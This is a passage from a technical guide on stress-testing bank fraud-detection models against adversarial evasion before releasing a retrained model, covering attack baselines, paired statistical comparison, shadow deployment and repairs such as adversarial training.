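All these methods can fail to find an attack that exists. For tree models, exact verification can settle the matter within the limits of the threat model. A tree gives the same output for every record that reaches the same leaf, so an ensemble has a finite number of possible totals. The verifier looks for the lowest total that any permitted alteration can reach:

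lowest F = minimum, over all permitted x, of Σₖ treeₖ(x)

If the lowest total is above the bank's threshold, no permitted alteration passes; otherwise, the verifier has found one that does.

Suppose the headphones payment has a total of −2.44 and the bank reviews any payment whose score exceeds 0.05, which corresponds to a total of −2.94. The fraudster can choose any amount from €130 to €230. In this invented model, one tree lowers the total by 0.4 for amounts below €150, and another lowers it by 0.3 for amounts above €200. No amount is both below €150 and above €200, so the fraudster can lower the total by at most 0.4, to −2.84. That is a score of about 0.055, so the bank still reviews the payment. Adding up the best result from each tree would give −3.14, which would pass, but no single amount produces that total.

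Adding up the lowest score the attacker can get from each tree is quick. If the sum stays above the threshold, the tester has proved that none of the changes being tested can keep the payment from being flagged. Otherwise, the verifier has to check which leaves a single input can reach together, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of trees.

Fraud testers can sometimes avoid this problem because fraudsters control only a few fields. The model's output changes only where a feature crosses a split, so the tester needs to try just one value between each pair of neighbouring splits. With 200 intervals for the amount, 50 for the time and 10 device types, each fraud has 100,000 combinations, and checking 150 frauds would take 15 million scorings, which is feasible offline. For each combination, the tester has to recompute features such as the ratio to the weekly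 average. The tester also has to treat the points at which old payments leave the window as additional time splits.

None of the fraud experiments described here used exact verification, so they don't show how well it works on a full-sized production model. A proof also covers only the changes the tester allowed. If the tester wrongly assumes in the threat model that fraudsters can't imitate a device, the proof doesn't cover fraudsters who do.

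### When a weak attack makes a model look strong

In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues tested XGBoost on the same anonymised card payments under two attacks. Its PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, so a bank that ran only one of them could conclude that its model was robust or useless, depending on which it chose.

The two attacks may not have had the same limits, however. Square Attack could move each feature by at most 0.1 standard deviations. Zeng and colleagues don't give a limit for HopSkipJump. If there was none, it could move each record any distance, and almost any model would fail. A PR-AUC of 0.002 is about what a random ranking would get, since only 0.17% of these payments are fraudulent.

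Square Attack changed an average of only 0.7 predictions per run, so the PR-AUC of 0.774 under this attack is probably close to the model's PR-AUC on unaltered payments. The 0.774 is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.223 over three runs.

Square Attack sometimes lowers PR-AUC more than HopSkipJump does. On the IEEE-CIS online payments, it lowered XGBoost's PR-AUC to 0.037, compared with 0.060 for HopSkipJump. On the Lending Club loans, the values were 0.179 and 0.185. HopSkipJump takes so much computing time that Zeng and colleagues ran it only twice on the first dataset and once on the second.

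The large gap on the card data shows that 0.774 is not evidence of robustness, because the attack that produced that figure changed almost nothing. The gap doesn't prove that HopSkipJump is the better search method.

When an attack fails, testers can gradually raise its budget to find out why. If it begins to succeed, the budget was too small, and testers have to decide whether real fraudsters face a similar limit. As a final check, testers can remove the budget and let the attack change every feature. The attack could then turn the fraud into an exact copy of a legitimate payment that the model passes, so if it still fails, something is wrong with the attack or its settings.

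Fok and colleagues' results would fail this check. Recall stayed at 0.56 when they raised ε above 2.2, which they interpret as a limit on FGSM's effectiveness. But a logistic regression's score is a weighted sum of the features, and FGSM moves every feature in the direction that lowers that score. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a large enough ε should make the model classify every fraud as legitimate.

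Some frauds may have seemed to resist the attack only because rounding kept FGSM from altering them. If a fraud's score is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, the gradient becomes zero and FGSM leaves the record unchanged.

### Can random guessing do better?

Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) argue that the usual approach, running existing adversarial attacks, isn't a viable way to assess a fraud-detection system. In their experiments, naive random sampling beat every attack they tested once they took the specifics of fraud detection into account. In a book chapter, Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) add that researchers have used images to study most attacks, and that it remains unclear how well these attacks apply to security problems.

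The FRAUD-RLA paper gives several reasons why existing attacks do badly. Many assume that the attacker can see every feature, including the card's history. They need many queries for each fraud, while a real fraudster has a limited number of cards. They are also designed to keep changes too small for a person to notice, although investigators look at only a few suspicious payments.

The first two reasons matter less for a bank that tests its own copy of the model, since the tester can see all the features and query it freely. The third still applies because a large change can be easy to make.

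Random sampling also does well for a simple mathematical reason. If a share p of all permitted alterations would pass, the chance of finding at least one in n independent tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the alterations pass, 300 random tries have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, but the chance drops to 3% if only 0.01% pass. A more elaborate search is therefore worth the effort mainly when successful alterations are rare.

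FRAUD-RLA partly answers the objection. It clearly beat random sampling against neural networks when some features were hidden, and against the random forest on the real card data when half or more of the features were outside the attacker's control. But against the random forest on simulated payments with hidden history, it reached 28%, compared with 26% for the best sampler, which drew values evenly from a range. When the attacker controlled every feature, the best sampler did at least as well as FRAUD-RLA on both simulated and real payments. Lunghi concludes in a doctoral thesis that traditional attacks are ineffective against card fraud detection, but that attacks designed for it can work.

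Testers can also run constraint-aware attacks such as CAA, which found valid alterations that most of the loan models missed. Djilani and colleagues compared CAA with unaltered records but not with random sampling under the same budget, so their results show that the models are vulnerable but not that finding the weaknesses required such an elaborate search.

For the bank, it makes no difference how a tester found a valid altered fraud that passes. The comparison with random sampling matters when an attack fails, because it can reveal that the failure was due to the attack. A test suite should therefore include four simple baselines, with the same rules for valid records as the main attacks and, for the two random ones, the same number of scorings:

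- **Unaltered frauds**, to find out how many pass without any attack.
- **Random valid values** for the fields that the fraudster controls.
- **Values drawn from genuine payments.** In the FRAUD-RLA experiments, fitting the sampler to more than 1,000 payments brought no significant improvement.
- **Attacks that worked on the old model**, replayed against the retrained one.

For boosted trees, the tester can add an evolutionary search and a decision-based attack from several starting points. If the fraudster controls only a few fields, the tester can also check every combination of values in those fields. For neural networks, CAA is a better choice than a gradient attack alone. If random sampling beats one of these methods, the tester should check that method's settings for mistakes before relying on its result.

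The tester should count a fraud as evaded if any of the attacks succeeds. Suppose the retrained model catches 150 frauds, and random sampling gets 40 of them through, the evolutionary search 70 and the decision-based attack 55. If these successes cover 90 different frauds, the combined success rate is 60%, compared with 47% for the best single attack.

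## How is the retrained model compared with the old one before release?

Attacking the retrained model on its own shows how many frauds get past it, but not which of them the old model would have stopped. The bank therefore tests both models on the same payments and compares them fraud by fraud. The work can go in this order:

1. Freeze both models, along with the code that computes their features.
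2. Set aside later payments with reliable labels.
3. Set the two thresholds so that both models stop the same share of legitimate payments.
4. Replay stored attacks on both models.
5. Search for fresh attacks on each model separately.
6. Compare the results for each fraud, by number and by money.
7. Run the new model silently beside the old one on live payments.
8. Release it with a way to return to the old model.

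This sequence is a proposal assembled from research, and only part of it is documented banking practice. Simonetto's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (2024), written with the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas, describes a four-week, partly manual validation before a new model goes live. The step of attacking each model separately comes from image research by Angioni and colleagues. The evidence for silent running comes from AI systems that control robots, and the evidence for a statistical pass mark comes from synthetic data.

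### Freezing the models and choosing the payments

Nobody should change either model once testing starts. If a team retrains the new model on the latest two months of data after it passes, the result is a third model that nobody has tested against attacks.

A major retraining makes freezing more expensive. If the bank has changed device-data suppliers, the old model still needs the old supplier's scores for every test payment, so the bank has to buy data from both suppliers for a while.

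The test payments should be later than the training data of both models. If the bank splits its records at random, two payments from the same fraud campaign can end up on opposite sides of the split, and the model gets credit for recognising a campaign it has already seen. Late labels limit how recent the test can be. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) writes the records available for a decision at time t as:

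Sₜ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : i ≤ t and oᵢ ≤ t}

Here xᵢ is the payment at time i, yᵢ is its label and oᵢ is the time when the label arrives.

Simonetto's thesis measures what happens when researchers ignore such delays. It compares 17 strategies for retraining a random forest that accepts or refuses transactions, using 1,093,587 transactions that BGL BNP Paribas recorded over 5.6 years. One strategy never retrains the model, one retrains it at fixed intervals, and the other 15 retrain it when a statistical detector signals a change in the data or in the model's errors or uncertainty. In the realistic version of the experiment, labels arrive after ten days and each new model goes into service 28 days after training.

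The strategies looked better than they were when tested without the delays. The best score was 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. According to Simonetto, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions on average, so this small gap represents roughly 1,100 transactions. The best detector without delays was also no longer the best with them. Simonetto did not attack the models in this experiment, so the results concern timing, not evasion.

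Because of these delays, the test data should start some time after the training data end. With a ten-day wait for labels and a 28-day validation, a model's first live payments are at least 38 days newer than anything in its training data. Testing it on payments from the day after its training data end would make it seem more up to date than it will ever be in service.

Leaving the full gap can be impractical. Suppose a bank waits 60 days for labels and starts a 28-day validation on 1 October. Payments up to 2 August then have reliable labels. To leave an 88-day gap before a test on July's payments, the bank would have to stop training at the end of March, and the model's newest training data would be almost seven months old when it went live. Instead, the bank can train the new model on payments up to May, set the thresholds on June's and attack the model with July's frauds. It can also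 test a second copy, trained only up to March, to estimate how much the full gap reduces performance.

Test labels can also favour the old model. If the bank labels a payment as fraud whenever the old model blocked it, it automatically marks the old model right in all those cases. The bank should label a payment as fraud only if a customer or investigator has confirmed it.

Testing only on recent payments may not reveal that an old fraud method works again after retraining. Ghiani and colleagues compared each updated malware detector with its predecessor on samples from earlier periods, and separately on samples from current and later periods. A fraud team can likewise keep a second test set of older confirmed frauds. It should report the results on that set separately, because one or both models may have been trained on those frauds.

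### Setting equal thresholds

Suppose both models send payments scoring above 0.05 to review, which flags 0.35% of legitimate payments under the old model and 0.8% under the new one. The new model will resist more attacks partly because it flags more payments of every kind. To remove this advantage, the tester scores the same 100,000 legitimate payments with both models and sets each model's threshold to flag its 350 highest-scoring payments. Boosted trees often give many payments the same score, so the two rates may not match exactly. If the bank has separate thresholds for reviewing and blocking, the tester has to match both.

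A threshold set on one month's payments will slightly miss its target false-positive rate in the next. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) set its threshold using recent scores and a budget of 0.15% of legitimate payments, or about 171 of the 114,044 in the test. The model flagged 190, or 0.167%. The tester should therefore set the thresholds on one period, run the attacks on another, and report each model's actual false-positive rate.

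Comparing the models at equal rates is fair, but if the bank plans to run the new model at a different rate, it also needs a result at the planned threshold. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold can become unsuitable as scores, crime rates and costs change, even while the model still ranks transactions well.

### Replaying old attacks and searching for new ones

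In a replay test, the team uses both models to score altered payments from earlier tests and real incidents. The test is fast and repeatable, and it covers tricks that fraudsters may already know. The archive of these payments should store the raw changes, such as "cut the price to €122", because the new model may compute its features differently.

Replaying archived attacks can reveal where the new model is worse than the old one only if the archive includes attacks that the old model stops. If the old model fails on every attack, the new model can only do as well or better. Attacks that the old model stops include failed attempts from past tests and attacks that worked on an earlier version until the bank fixed the weakness. Even with these, replay can miss a new weakness caused by retraining, because the archive contains only attacks that somebody has already tried.

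Fresh attacks are searches for each model's own weak points, but they may miss some. Many search methods also make random choices, so a search that fails on one run might succeed on another. To measure this variation, the tester can attack the old model twice with different random seeds. If the model still catches 30 of 2,000 frauds in the first run but misses them in the second, about 30 of the apparent losses in the main comparison could come from randomness in the search alone.

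A quick cross-check removes some of these false losses. Suppose 120 frauds seem to have lost their protection because the tester found an attack on the new model but not on the old one. The tester scores those 120 altered payments with the old model, and 20 of them pass. The old model was already vulnerable to those 20, which leaves 100 apparent losses. The tester checks the apparent gains the same way, by running the attacks that beat the old model against the new one.

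Experience can also bias the comparison. A team that has attacked the old model for years knows which starting points work on it, and may be less effective at finding attacks on the new model. Giving both searches the same number of scorings doesn't fix that, so the team also needs time to adapt its attacks to the new model.

The rules for a valid attack can change which model ranks first. Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack on a neural network, XGBoost and a combination of models, using the IEEE-CIS online payment data. When the attack ignored the domain constraints, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC and XGBoost the lowest. After the researchers discarded the records that violated those constraints, XGBoost ranked first and the neural network last. A bank replacing one of these two models with the other could therefore find the new model either better or worse, so it should set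 the threat model before anyone sees the results. Neither replay nor fresh attacks cover frauds outside the threat model.

### Comparing the models fraud by fraud

Suppose the bank has 2,000 confirmed frauds. A model is robust to one of these frauds if it stops the original and the tester finds no altered version that gets past it.

| | New model withstands | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
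| **Old model withstands** | 1,100 | 100 | 1,200 |
| **Old model fails** | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| **Total** | 1,300 | 700 | 2,000 |

Robustness rises from 60% to 65%, but 100 frauds that the old model withstood now get through. These are the robustness negative flips, and they make up 5% of all the frauds. With p = 0.05 and n = 2,000, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 5% ± 1.0 points

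The true share of newly exposed frauds is therefore likely to be between about 4% and 6%.

For the overall change, let g be the 200 gains and l the 100 losses. The change is (g − l)/n, or five points, and its standard error is:

√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n = 0.86 points

This gives a 95% interval of 3.3 to 6.7 points. Treating the two models' results as if they came from separate samples would widen it to 2.0 to 8.0 points. Testing both models on the same frauds makes the comparison more precise because the 1,700 frauds on which they agree cancel out.

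McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the frauds on which the models disagree. It divides the net gain by the square root of the number of disagreements. Here, 100/√300 is about 5.8, far more than chance would explain. In one pair of image classifiers that Angioni and colleagues compared, the replacement succeeded on 144 photographs where the old model failed, and failed on 126 where the old model succeeded. The same calculation gives 18/√270, or about 1.1. Two equally robust models would differ by at least that much about 27% of the time, so the replacement's better average may have been luck.

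These calculations assume that the frauds are independent, but often they aren't. One gang may have made 50 of the payments with the same device and trick. Suppose the 2,000 frauds come from 200 groups of ten, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The data then carry about as much information as 2,000/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or roughly 540, independent frauds, and the interval for newly exposed frauds widens to 3.2% to 6.8%.

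### Weighting the frauds by money

Counting frauds treats a €30 purchase and a €9,000 transfer alike. Suppose the frauds in the example have these average amounts:

| Result | Frauds | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models withstand | 1,100 | €500 | €550,000 |
| Only the old model withstands | 100 | €2,400 | €240,000 |
| Only the new model withstands | 200 | €300 | €60,000 |
| Both fail | 600 | €250 | €150,000 |

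Measured by value, the old model withstands attacks on payments worth €790,000 of the €1 million total, or 79%. The new model protects a larger number of payments, but they are worth only €610,000, or 61%.

Even this conclusion may not hold, because a fraudster often has to lower the amount to get through. Suppose the 100 newly exposed frauds pass the new model only after the fraudster cuts them from €2,400 to €500 each, so the bank loses €50,000. Suppose the 200 that only the old model misses pass it at €280 each instead of €300, so the bank loses €56,000. On these 300 frauds, the bank now loses €6,000 less with the new model. The tester also has to include the 600 frauds that get past both models, since one model may let larger amounts through than the other.

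The simple interval for percentages doesn't apply to a total in euros, which a few large frauds can dominate. Instead, the tester can draw 2,000 frauds from the set at random, allowing repeats, calculate the difference in losses between the two models, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate interval for the difference. If frauds come in groups, the tester should draw whole groups.

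### When there are too few frauds

Public fraud datasets can be too small for comparing a retrained model with the old one. Each *FraudBench* test set of anonymised card payments holds only about ten frauds, partly because Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the data.

If none of the ten flips, the new model may still have a serious weakness. When a share p of all frauds would flip, the chance of seeing none in n independent frauds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

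p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Frauds tested, with no flips | Highest compatible flip rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Using the whole card dataset would have put about 97 frauds in the test set and lowered the limit to about 3%. A bank can pool several months of frauds, though the oldest may no longer resemble current ones. Running more attacks on the same ten frauds makes each result more reliable but doesn't show how the model handles frauds outside the sample. Results for a small group, such as frauds on a new product, are limited in the same way even if the full test set is large.

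### How could a bank set the pass mark?

Pande and Zeng (2026), in *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*, studied a similar decision for combinations of simple fraud rules, namely how clearly the test result must exceed the user's minimum precision or recall before the rules go into use. One option is to accept any measured result above the minimum, and a stricter one is to require that the lower end of a 95% confidence interval exceed it.

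In one experiment, the later data came from the same simulated source as the validation data. The table shows how often each policy deployed rules and how often those rules then fell short on 100,000 new records.

| Validation records | Measured result: used | Fell short | Lower limit: used | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 97.5% | 20.6% | 61.3% | 0% |
| 15,000 | 96.7% | 9.9% | 90.2% | 0% |
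| 150,000 | 95.9% | 4.5% | 92.5% | 0% |

The stricter policy avoided failures but rejected many more candidates when data were scarce. More validation data removed most of that disadvantage.

Pande and Zeng also ran a larger experiment with 6,400 simulated datasets, some of which had changes in the later data. Under the stricter policy, the share of rules that fell short was 29.1 percentage points lower on average, and the share put into use was 31.7 points lower. With twice as much validation data, more rules passed the stricter policy, but slightly more of those then fell short. A confidence interval accounts for chance in the sample, but not for changes in fraud after the test. The experiments also did not involve attackers, so they support the statistical method but not any particular pass mark for robustness.

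Applied to the 2,000 frauds, a bank could require three things before release:

- **Overall robustness must not fall.** The lower limit of the change is +3.3 points, so the new model passes.
- **At most 5% of frauds may be newly exposed.** The measured share is exactly 5%, but the upper limit is about 6%, so the model fails. It would pass with a limit of 8%.
- **Losses under attack must not rise.** The result depends on whether the bank counts the original amounts or the amounts that get through. The second is closer to what it would lose.

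The choice between 5% and 8% is a business judgement, and the bank should make it before the test. Otherwise, a team that wants to release the model can pick whichever limit the model meets. The bank also needs a minimum level of robustness that doesn't depend on the old model, since a very weak predecessor is easy to beat. If the team tries several retrained models and keeps the best, it should test that one on fresh data or tighten the confidence level, as Pande and Zeng did when they chose among 385 combinations.

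The flips are worth examining even if the model passes. If 60 of the 100 frauds that can newly evade the model do so with the same easy change, a fraudster who discovers it can repeat it thousands of times, which makes it more serious than 100 unrelated weaknesses.

### Running the new model silently

During silent running, often called shadow deployment, the new model scores live payments while the old one still makes the decisions. Staff can check whether the new model receives all its features in time and flags about as many payments as they expected. If it flagged 0.35% of legitimate payments in testing but flags 2% of all live payments, a data field from a supplier may be arriving empty.

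Evidence from robotics suggests that silent testing finds problems that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI systems that control robots, first in isolation and then silently. In each run, the silent stage revealed an average of 17 more departures from the system's policies, and eight cases of unstable repeated attempts that the isolated tests could not detect. The isolated tests were also useful, because they found every case in which an upgrade had made recovery from errors worse.

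Running the new model silently alongside the old one provides little evidence about evasion. Fraudsters learn from which payments pass or fail, and the old model still determines that, so they have no reason yet to adapt to the new one. Many fraud labels will also arrive only after the silent period has ended.

The bank can then let the new model decide for a small share of customers. It should assign each account, rather than each payment, to one of the models. If payments were assigned at random, a fraudster could retry a rejected payment until it reached the model that accepts it.

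To be able to return to the old model, the bank must keep a copy of it and maintain access to its features, thresholds and supplier data. Someone must also have the authority to switch at any hour. The bank can agree in advance what triggers a return, such as twice the expected number of alerts or a cluster of confirmed frauds that the old model would have stopped. The old model becomes less effective while out of use, because fraud continues to change and the model's known weaknesses remain.

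### What waiting costs, and the case for an emergency test

While the tests run, the old model keeps missing the new frauds that prompted the retraining. Simonetto found that halving the 28-day wait before release improved the retraining strategies' results, and doubling it made them worse. The harm from any particular month's delay is hard to predict. Without retraining, the BGL BNP Paribas model's score varied between 0.517 and 0.610 across batches of 20,000 transactions, and the highest score came well after the start.

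Suppose the full test takes 28 days and an emergency version takes three. If the new model would save €20,000 a day, the extra 25 days cost €500,000. The longer test is worth that if:

chance that it finds a serious weakness the short test misses × loss it prevents > daily saving × extra days

With a 10% chance, the loss it prevents would have to exceed €5 million. If the new model saved only €2,000 a day, that threshold would fall to €500,000. The bank can only guess the chance until it has records from several retrainings. Returning quickly to the old model reduces the possible loss.

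An emergency test is easiest to justify during a sudden wave of fraud, such as the one that doubled a payment firm's loss rate in January 2023. In three days, a team can match the thresholds, replay the archive, and run random sampling and one stronger search on the most valuable frauds. It can then release the model to some customers while it finishes the full test.

But the evidence is also weakest during a wave of fraud. Few of the new frauds have confirmed labels, and others may be labeled as legitimate in the training data. With 60 confirmed frauds and no flips, the true flip rate could still be almost 5%. A short search also finds fewer attacks. And if a team can skip four weeks of work by declaring an emergency, it may start declaring emergencies often.

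The bank may not need a major retraining to respond to a new fraud pattern. It can add a temporary rule against the pattern, or update the old model with the latest confirmed frauds, and keep the rebuilt model on its normal schedule. If neither works and losses are high, an emergency release of the rebuilt model is easier to defend when it covers few customers and expires automatically unless the model passes the full test.

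## What can be done if the retrained model fails?

A bank whose retrained model fails the comparison can repair the model, add protection outside it or keep the old one in service. The right choice depends on why the model failed.

### Finding the cause

In the earlier example, 100 of 2,000 frauds could get past the new model but not the old one. To find out which features are responsible, the tester reruns the attack on those 100 frauds, changing one raw field at a time. If 60 of them pass when only the amount is lowered, the new model probably relies too much on that field.

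For customer groups, the tester compares failure rates rather than counts. Suppose 40 of the 100 frauds hit customers of a recently acquired bank, who account for 200 of the 2,000 frauds. Their failure rate is 20%, compared with 3.3% for everyone else. The team can then retrain without the acquired bank's records, as in the search for corrupted data. If most of the failures disappear, the model was learning something false from those records. If the failures remain, the model may have too few examples of fraud against these customers.

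When a bank changes the data and the type of model together, it can train the two missing combinations to separate the effects. The table shows invented numbers of newly exposed frauds for each:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0 (the old model) | 85 |
| Neural network | 20 | 100 |

Changing only the data exposes 85 frauds, so going back to boosted trees would not solve the problem.

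The cause suggests what to try first:

| Cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|
| Wrong or corrupted labels | Correct or remove the records and retrain |
| Few examples of an older type of fraud | Put older confirmed frauds back into the training data |
| Reliance on a feature that is cheap to change | Train on altered frauds, or use the feature less |
| Loss of resistance that the old model had | Penalise such losses during training |
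| One narrow trick | Add a rule or extra authentication |

Training on altered frauds is a poor fix for wrong labels, because the mislabelled records stay in the data and the model keeps learning from them that similar payments are safe.

### Training on altered frauds

Melo and colleagues developed a version of adversarial training for boosted trees:

1. Train an ordinary model.
2. Select some of the training frauds and search for the changes that lower their scores most, updating the computed features each time.
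3. Replace the originals with the altered frauds and add more trees to the model.
4. Attack a separate set of frauds, and repeat from step 2 until performance under attack stops improving.

In the final experiments, altering 5% of the training frauds was enough.

Melo and colleagues measured the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, for false-positive rates up to 1%. The ordinary model scored 0.42 on unaltered payments. Adversarial training lowered this score by 4% to 7%, to about 0.39–0.40, but prevented a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Very aggressive attacks made the ordinary model no better than random guessing.

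The attack budget used in training also affects which attacks the model resists. A model trained on attacks of up to 30 points resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. But switching to a new card takes more than 30 points, so a bank that expects fraudsters to switch cards needs to train with a larger budget, even if the model then resists small attacks less well.

Zeng and colleagues tested adversarial training on a neural network and compared it with two simpler defences. The table shows PR-AUC under attack. On the three datasets with domain constraints, the attack satisfied the main constraints and changed only features that the attacker controls.

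| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Anonymised card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

The improvement on Lending Club is large and varied little between runs. The repaired model performed about as well under attack as the undefended model did without an attack (0.308). The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov are less certain because they are not much larger than the variation between the three runs. There was also little to repair on IEEE-CIS, since the undefended model's PR-AUC without an attack was only 0.433.

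Zeng and colleagues trained and tested the repaired models with the same attack algorithm and the same limit on changes to records, so the results don't show whether the models would resist a different attack. They also don't report how well these models performed on unaltered records, so readers can't tell whether the repair reduced that performance.

Clipping replaces extreme values with the nearest value within three standard deviations of the average. If payments average €100 with a standard deviation of €200, the model treats a €5,000 payment as €700. Clipping did not help on any of the four datasets. The attack moved each numeric feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely needed an extreme value. Clipping may also have removed useful information about unusually large payments.

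The ensemble averages the scores of a logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network. It had the highest PR-AUC on the anonymised card payments, but scored far below the undefended neural network on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, so combining models doesn't guarantee better resistance. Zeng and colleagues treat the ensemble as a different model, not a repair of the neural network.

### Adding artificial frauds before an attack

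Paladini and colleagues designed a defence against fraudsters who imitate a customer's usual amounts and payment times. It takes real, legitimate transfers and keeps the amount and time, but changes fields such as the recipient's account, the internet address and the session. In one example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a transfer of the same amount, at the same time, to a Spanish account over a different connection.

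A first version of the model scores these artificial frauds. The bank discards those the model catches, labels those it misses as fraud, and puts them in the training data in place of the original transfers. The bank then trains the final model, and repeats the process at every retraining. The method works with any type of model, but assumes that the initial training data contain no undetected attacks.

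The table shows how the defence changed the average amount stolen in the simulated attacks on 30 victims, with retraining every two weeks. The support vector machine classifies transfers by a weighted sum of their features. The active-learning system combines a random forest with a neural network that looks for unusual records.

| Bank's model | No knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge, including the defence |
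|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −86% | −73% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Active-learning system | −6% | −56% | −24% |

These figures are averages over the attacker's three strategies. In the individual settings where the attacker had no or partial knowledge, thefts fell by 45% to 100% for every model except the active-learning system, whose results ranged from a 71% fall to a 31.89% rise (from €46,622 to €61,491). Paladini and colleagues say in their introduction that the defence reduced thefts by 31.89% to 95.55%, but their detailed results show that the 31.89% was this increase.

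The defence worked mainly by catching a fraudster's first attempts. Once a fraud had passed and entered the training data, the model was less effective at stopping later ones. In one setting, the amount stolen from the bank that used the support vector machine grew by 256% a week with the defence and by 83% without it. The defence still reduced the total stolen by 68%, because the attacker succeeded against fewer victims.

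#### The cost in false alarms

False positives rose by 13.37% to 82.72% in relative terms, depending on the model. A model that used to flag 5,000 of 100,000 legitimate transfers would now flag about 5,670 to 9,140. This is probably because honest customers also pay new recipients over unfamiliar connections, and the artificial frauds train the model to flag that pattern.

Some of the reduction in theft may come from the repaired model flagging more transfers overall. Paladini and colleagues chose settings that at most doubled the false positives, but did not compare the models at equal false-positive rates. A bank could test this by raising the repaired model's threshold until it flags only as many legitimate transfers as the model did before the repair, then repeating the attack.

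Adding more artificial frauds doesn't always help. For most models, errors on attacked transfers fell until artificial cases made up about 30% of the training frauds, then began to rise. The best share ranged from 10% for XGBoost to 50% for the support vector machine.

The type of artificial fraud used in training also matters. Paladini and colleagues also trained the neural network on alterations made with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. After this training, thefts by an attacker with no knowledge rose by 13%, whereas training on the imitation frauds reduced them by 57%. FGSM changes the computed features directly, while the simulated fraudster made new transfers that resembled the victim's usual ones.

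### Keeping the old model's protection

Ordinary adversarial training can improve a model's average resistance and still expose frauds that the old model stopped. Angioni and colleagues address this with robustness-congruent adversarial training, which adds two terms to the usual training loss. For an altered record x′ with true label y, the loss is:

loss = γ · L(y, new(x′)) + α · D(new(x′), source(x′)) + β · I[old(x′) = y] · D(new(x′), old(x′))

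The software searches for the alteration that makes this loss largest, then adjusts the model to reduce it. Each term has a different purpose:

- **Learn the correct answer.** L measures the new model's error on the altered record, as in ordinary adversarial training.
- **Stay close to a good starting point.** "Source" is an already trained model that is more accurate and more robust than the old one. D is half the squared difference between two models' outputs, so this term discourages the new model from losing the source model's strengths.
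- **Keep what the old model got right.** I is 1 if the old model classifies the altered record correctly and 0 otherwise. The new model therefore copies the old one only where the old one was right.

The weights γ, α and β add up to 1. Suppose the old model outputs 0.5 for an altered fraud, where anything above 0 means "stop", and the new model outputs −0.3. Then D is ½ · 0.8² = 0.32, and with β = 0.4 the last term adds 0.128 to the loss. Training reduces this term by moving the new output back towards 0.5. If the old model had missed the altered fraud too, the last term would be zero.

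Angioni and colleagues report that their method made image classifiers more accurate and robust while limiting both ordinary and robustness negative flips, and that it outperformed the competing methods. One of those methods also trained on attacked images but used the old model as the reference throughout.

These experiments did not test the method on fraud data, and it suits neural networks better than boosted trees because it continues training an existing model. A team using boosted trees could borrow the idea by giving extra weight to altered frauds that the old model stops. Either way, the old model has to score the training records, so the bank still needs the old features and supplier data.

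Dai and colleagues' regularised continual robust training is meant to help models resist new kinds of attack without losing protection against earlier ones. It penalises large differences between the model's outputs for a record before and after an attack, so a fraud model trained this way would give similar scores to the €180 headphones and the €122 pair. The penalty doesn't require an old model, but the evidence again comes from images. It also doesn't guarantee that the old protection survives, so the team should keep examples of every earlier attack in its test set.

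### Using easily changed features less often

Tan and colleagues argue that adversarial training based on small changes is inadequate for fraud detection. It teaches a model to resist attacks that differ only slightly from its training records, but fraudsters can make much larger changes. The model also stays the same after deployment, so fraudsters can keep looking for its weak points.

Their system, GAMER, makes it uncertain which features the model will use. It treats the choice as a game in which the bank decides whether to use a feature and the fraudster decides whether to pay to falsify it. Their one-feature example, in which falsification raises the share of missed frauds from 20.71% to 37.59%, shows how this works. Falsifying the feature costs $4, a successful fraud brings in $50, and a model that ignores the feature misses 25% of frauds. The fraudster's expected profit is therefore:

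| | Fraudster falsifies it | Fraudster leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the feature | $8.50 | $12.50 |
| Model uses the feature | $14.80 | $10.36 |

If the bank always uses the feature, the fraudster falsifies it and expects $14.80. If the bank never uses it, the fraudster saves the $4 and expects $12.50. The bank does better by using the feature with a probability p that makes both of the fraudster's options equally profitable:

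p = min(1, C / ΔU)

C is the cost of falsifying the feature, and ΔU is how much this raises the fraudster's income when the model uses the feature. Here ΔU is $18.80 − $10.36 = $8.44, so p is about 0.47 and the fraudster expects about $11.48 either way. (Tan and colleagues print a probability of 0.45, which doesn't quite match their payoffs.)

For the payment company's real data, ΔU was estimated as √(100 · C), where $100 was the assumed gain from a successful fraud. With the security experts' cost estimates, the model used the cheapest group of features 65% of the time and the other two groups 85% and 90% of the time.

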